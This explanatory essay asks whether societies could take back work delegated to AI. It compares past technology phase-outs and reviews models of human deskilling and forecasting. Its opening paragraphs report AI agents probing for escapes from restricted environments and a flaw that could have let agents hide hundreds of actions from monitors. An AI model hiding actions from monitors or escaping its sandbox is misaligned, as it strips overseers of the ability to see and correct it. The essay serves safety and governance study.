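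OpenAI gave AI systems more work as part of its response. Teams of AI agents tested whether they could escape from their own restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an expanded monitoring system that passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. Staff are still expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

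Automated monitoring also has weaknesses. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's November announcement included one limit on delegation. After completing a new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help develop later models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The rule delays giving work to a new model, but older models can presumably keep doing their existing work.

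*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it does not show who decided what to build or who checked the result. Most of this change happened in little over a year, so many of Anthropic's engineers must still know how to write the code themselves. But UNN reports that a METR study published in November found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company that returned this work to people while its rivals did not would lose much of that speed.

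## What a fair historical rate says about reversing delegation to AI

Suppose a fair list showed that governments complete a quarter of the phase-outs they attempt. Anyone who applied that rate to AI would be assuming that taking tasks back from AI systems is about as hard as giving up leaded petrol, coal power or voting machines. The assumption is more reasonable for a single system in one agency than for AI across a whole economy.

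### How past cases compare with delegation to AI

The table compares broad delegation, in which AI does much of the work of firms and governments, with the cases from earlier sections. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Uses | Suppliers | Penalty for quitting alone | Working alternative | Do people need it to decide on a retreat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded road petrol | One | Very few | Small | Unleaded petrol | No |
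| CFCs | Several, all narrow | Few | Moderate, until a treaty bound rivals | Substitutes for most uses | No |
| Coal | Power, steel, cement, chemicals | Many | Large where alternatives cost more | Good for power, weaker for steel | No |
| Dutch voting machines | One | Few | None | Paper ballots | Slightly, since they counted votes for parliament |
| A welfare algorithm | One | Usually one | Small | Human assessors, if they remain | No |
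| Broad delegation to AI | Very many | Few leading developers, many firms building on their models | Potentially large | Human work, while people can still do it | Possibly, and more so over time |

Coal resembles broad delegation to AI more closely than the cancelled government algorithms do, even though the algorithms are closer in subject matter. A steelmaker that gives up coal, or a bank that gives up AI, may lose customers to a competitor that has not, whereas a welfare office that switches off its fraud detector has no competitors.

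The range of a technology's uses also affects whether an alternative to it survives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier automation either made workers more efficient or took over a narrow task such as weaving or arithmetic. A person with a calculator still had to know which sum to do. If AI can do the sum and also decide when it is needed, fewer people keep practising the surrounding work, and it is harder to find anyone who could resume the task.

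### Whether people can still decide to stop

Most technologies that governments have phased out did physical work, such as cooling food or turning turbines. A cabinet could debate leaded petrol without relying on it, because people did the arguing, voting and judging. AI can do some of that work too, so officials might come to rely on AI to estimate the cost of withdrawing it, draft the law and check whether firms comply.

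Voting machines are a partial exception, because a rigged machine could have helped elect politicians who wanted to keep it. But Dutch campaigners exposed the flaw and ministers acted on it without relying on the machines.

This dependence is central to the argument about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even history's most abhorrent regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government that no longer relied on people might be able to ignore public demands to reverse delegation to AI.

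This dependence is also rare in the record because of how researchers count cases. A society that had lost the ability to decide could not attempt a reversal, so even a complete list of attempts would omit the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

People can delegate decisions and still be able to take them back. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares AI with elected representatives, to whom citizens already delegate lawmaking. This delegation remains democratic as long as citizens can understand, criticise and replace their representatives, with the help of courts, journalists and opposition parties. The equivalent for AI would not require everyone to be an expert, as long as some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, those affected can challenge them, and institutions can change them.

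### What people lose when they stop doing a task

The argument for a lasting difference between AI and past technologies is that the alternative to AI is human ability, which fades with disuse. Paper ballots, by contrast, remain usable even after a period of disuse. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which people who delegate a task get less practice, so doing it themselves becomes harder or more expensive, which makes further delegation more attractive.

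Experiments have found a short-term version of the problem. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their results at first, but they did worse and gave up more often once it was gone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in the fractions task, people who lost their AI assistant without warning solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had one. The trials do not show how long the effect lasts or whether practice would reverse it.

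Evidence from workplaces is thinner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses the best-known example, a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. But the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same class of AI did not improve detection.

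Organisations can lose more than individual skill. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what is missing after an organisation removes an AI system: trained staff, knowledge that nobody wrote down, and confidence in human judgement. The American charity that dismissed its helpline staff before withdrawing its chatbot had this problem within weeks, even though the staff had not lost their skills.

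A simple test of how well people work without AI could also miss part of the loss. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* constructs two training histories after which people are equally accurate without AI, at 68 per cent, but catch different numbers of the AI's mistakes. People who can still do a job may therefore be poor at noticing when they need to take it back from the AI.

### A model in which lost skill barely returns

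*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this feedback mathematically. H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), D is the share of tasks people delegate, and K is the AI's skill.

change in skill = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which is faster when people already have some skill (H + ε), have room to improve (1 − H) and do some of the work themselves (1 − D). The second part is forgetting, which increases with delegation and with the amount of skill people still have. The constants α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting, and ε, normally 0.01, lets people relearn even when they have no skill left.

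change in delegation = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI's ability (K) exceeds their own skill (H), and when others delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. As skill falls, the gap K − H widens, so people delegate more and skill falls further. As long as K is below 1, the equations have two stable end states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

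Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people who began with a skill of about 0.8. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90 and 0.05 when it was 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85. This threshold comes from random variation between the simulated people, which pushes some of them into the dependent state. Without that variation, the equations have no threshold below K = 1.

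Recovery is slow because learning depends on existing skill. With no delegation and α at 0.05, a society with half of full skill gains about 0.013 per time unit, about 25 times the 0.0005 gained by a society with no skill. Solving the first equation gives the time needed to return to half of full skill.

| Remaining skill when AI use ends | Time units if ε is 0.01 | Time units if ε is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
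| 0.25 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 42 | 31 |
| 0 | 92 | 45 |

The last column represents a society that has kept training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which Park and colleagues recommend to keep ε above about 0.10. This would halve the recovery time from zero.

The paper gives conflicting figures for recovery time. One passage gives 77.8 time units when ε is 0.01. Another gives about 2,000 for a climb from zero to half of full skill, though the equation gives 92. According to the paper, a society that delegated for a decade would also need centuries of practice without AI to recover. But the simulations do not fix the length of a time unit, and if it is a month, 92 units are less than eight years.

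The slow recovery follows from the assumption that people with almost no skill learn almost nothing. If good teachers could help beginners learn as efficiently as half-skilled people do in the model, recovery from zero skill would take about 27 units instead of 92. An even less realistic-looking result is that full dependence remains stable in the equations when K is zero, so social pressure alone would keep people delegating to a machine that could do nothing.

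Park and colleagues compared the model with school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet use as a stand-in for delegation, and found a close match. But the scores had other possible causes, including curriculum changes, and no country withdrew the internet, so the comparison did not test whether skill returns. The medical estimate of forgetting comes from the disputed colonoscopy study. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the threshold or the two stable states, and they call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

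*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), another untested theory, also predicts that skill holds up for a while and then drops sharply. It proposes a useful test, which is to follow individuals over time and measure their unaided performance. A steady decline would refute the theory.

Regular practice without AI helps in the model, but less than the headline 92 per cent improvement suggests. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks themselves raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, still well under half of the 0.8 they started with. Only a 40 per cent requirement keeps skill above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as resilient. Frequent AI breakdowns have a similar effect because they force people to practise.

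The range of tasks AI covers also matters. Park and colleagues explain the safety of calculators by assuming they affect 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, compared with 80 per cent for AI. In a version of their model with two skills, people who delegate one can use the spare time to improve the other, but this stops helping once AI can do both.

### The proposed reversibility threshold

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to institutions in a future where AI matches people at most cognitive work. The paper's "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human capacity through their normal processes. Rebuilding is still physically possible, but it would take so much money over so long a period that institutions always prefer to spend the money on AI. A crisis that made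 AI unreliable might change that preference.

In Sahoo's model, institutional capacity shrinks each year by 8 per cent multiplied by the share of decisions delegated, plus another 9 per cent if nobody uses it. An institution that delegates everything and never exercises its own judgement loses 17 per cent a year, or more than half in four years. The simulations cross the threshold after about 18 years, or about 25 if people can formally contest AI decisions and rules direct attention to high-impact problems. With protected budgets for long-term work, they cross it after about 38 years.

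These dates should carry little weight as forecasts. The equation for capacity has terms for loss but none for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise under it. Sahoo also leaves where the threshold lies for major institutions as an open research question, and expects it to depend on how fast AI improves and how deeply institutions delegate. The suggested warning signs are more useful, because researchers could start measuring some of them now. They include how often officials challenge AI recommendations and how long policy experts stay in jobs concerned with prevention.

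*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three steps that arguments for permanent delegation tend to combine: people transfer authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, then lose any realistic way to restore it. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that delegation is permanent has to explain how all of these would fail.

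### Resistance to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that people in them hardly resist. As examples of resistance, Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters, who struck in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than textile workers were. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so delegation may go much further in some than in others.

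Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. The reaction could come before the technology arrives, while people still have the jobs and votes that give them influence.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into dependence. It is weaker evidence that a retreat would succeed, because resistance mainly affects how often governments attempt one. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Differences between countries might help more, since a country that kept its human experts could train others. But that country could also fall behind economically and come under pressure to delegate. Jedlička does not estimate how likely any of these paths is.

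### Keeping a way back

Organisations can prepare for withdrawal while they still have the skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the loss of skill depends on how people use AI, not only on whether they have it. An education study that Park and colleagues cite supports this. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 per cent lower on exams without it than students who had never had access, but a version that gave hints instead of direct answers eliminated the loss.

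In medical training, *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes the loss of an existing skill as the most straightforward harm to remedy in principle, because teachers can reinstate the missing practice. Tests can also reveal the decline. Reinstating practice is a less obvious remedy for trainees who never learned the skill, and over a generation they could become most of the workforce.

Aviation has a precedent for deliberate practice, as the FAA has recommended that airline pilots fly manually more often. For office teams, *HAIF* (2026) proposes a register of every task delegated to AI and a rule that staff must be able to take any of them back without difficulty or stigma. That rule means little if staff have no time to use it, and *HAIF* warns that pressure for productivity tends to increase delegation.

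A fallback requires only some people to stay in practice. Suppose a country needs 10,000 benefit assessors, and each trained assessor can train four more a year. If it has kept 500, it will have 12,500 after two years, but if it has kept only five, it will take five years to pass 10,000. A small reserve therefore saves time, and even a tiny one is far better than none. But this calculation assumes that trainees are available and that the government is willing to pay them to do work that AI does more cheaply.

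### Combining history with judgement about AI

A forecaster can use both past phase-outs and AI's own features by taking a weighted average:

estimate = w × historical rate + (1 − w) × estimate from AI's own features

Suppose governments completed 25 per cent of attempted reversals in similar past cases, and someone who considers AI's own features puts the chance of success at 5 per cent. Giving the historical rate a weight of one half produces an estimate of 15 per cent, while a weight of one fifth produces 9 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the choice of weight needs a reason.

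One way to weigh the historical rate against a separate judgement about AI is to estimate how many past cases each is worth. If there are 20 similar, independent past attempts, and the judgement seems as informative as another 20, the historical rate gets half the weight. If the 20 past attempts differ so much from AI that they are only as informative as five close matches, the historical rate gets 5 out of 25, or one fifth.

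The forecaster should name the differences that justify such a discount and, where possible, test them against the record. If past phase-outs with a large penalty for quitting failed no more often than the rest, that penalty is a poor reason to discount history. The forecaster can't use the record to test the effect of losing the ability to decide, and has to rely on argument for that.

Another option is to use only the most similar cases, but a smaller sample makes the estimate less certain. Five successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 25 per cent, and is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 47 per cent. One success in four is also 25 per cent, but is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 70 per cent.

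Putting less weight on history means relying more on the judgement about AI, so it does not make the estimate more cautious in every sense. If that judgement could reasonably be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, giving a weight of one fifth to a historical rate of 25 per cent produces a combined estimate of 6 to 21 per cent. The forecaster also risks counting the same evidence twice. Someone who arrived at 5 per cent by starting from the history of phase-outs and adjusting downwards has already included that history.

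How much weight the historical rate deserves depends on what has been delegated. Once someone has compiled the record of cancelled systems fairly, it should get most of the weight in judging whether one welfare office could stop using one algorithm, because the past cases are similar enough, but much less in judging whether an economy that runs largely on AI could reverse that reliance.

In either case, the estimate applies only after a government has decided to withdraw. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it will ever decide to, and a 15 per cent chance that it will then succeed, the chance of a deliberate reversal is 6 per cent. Loss of skill mainly lowers the chance of success, while loss of political influence could lower both chances.

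### Two mistakes about precedent

Some people dismiss history because AI is new, which in the formula means setting w to zero and relying entirely on judgement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison note that nuclear weapons have a narrow purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison valuable, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The failure of the Baruch Plan also offers a lesson. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI could meet the same objection.

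The lack of a precedent does not prove that reversal is impossible. In 1985 no country had finished phasing out leaded petrol, and by 2021 every country had done so for road vehicles. No government is known to have tried to withdraw AI from most of its economy, so there are no successes or failures to count. Even if ten governments had tried and all had failed, the results would be compatible with a success rate as high as 28 per cent.

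It is also not reassuring that no society has yet permanently lost control to its machines. Jedlička notes that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but warns that it would be survivorship bias to expect the same with AI that is cognitively superior to people.
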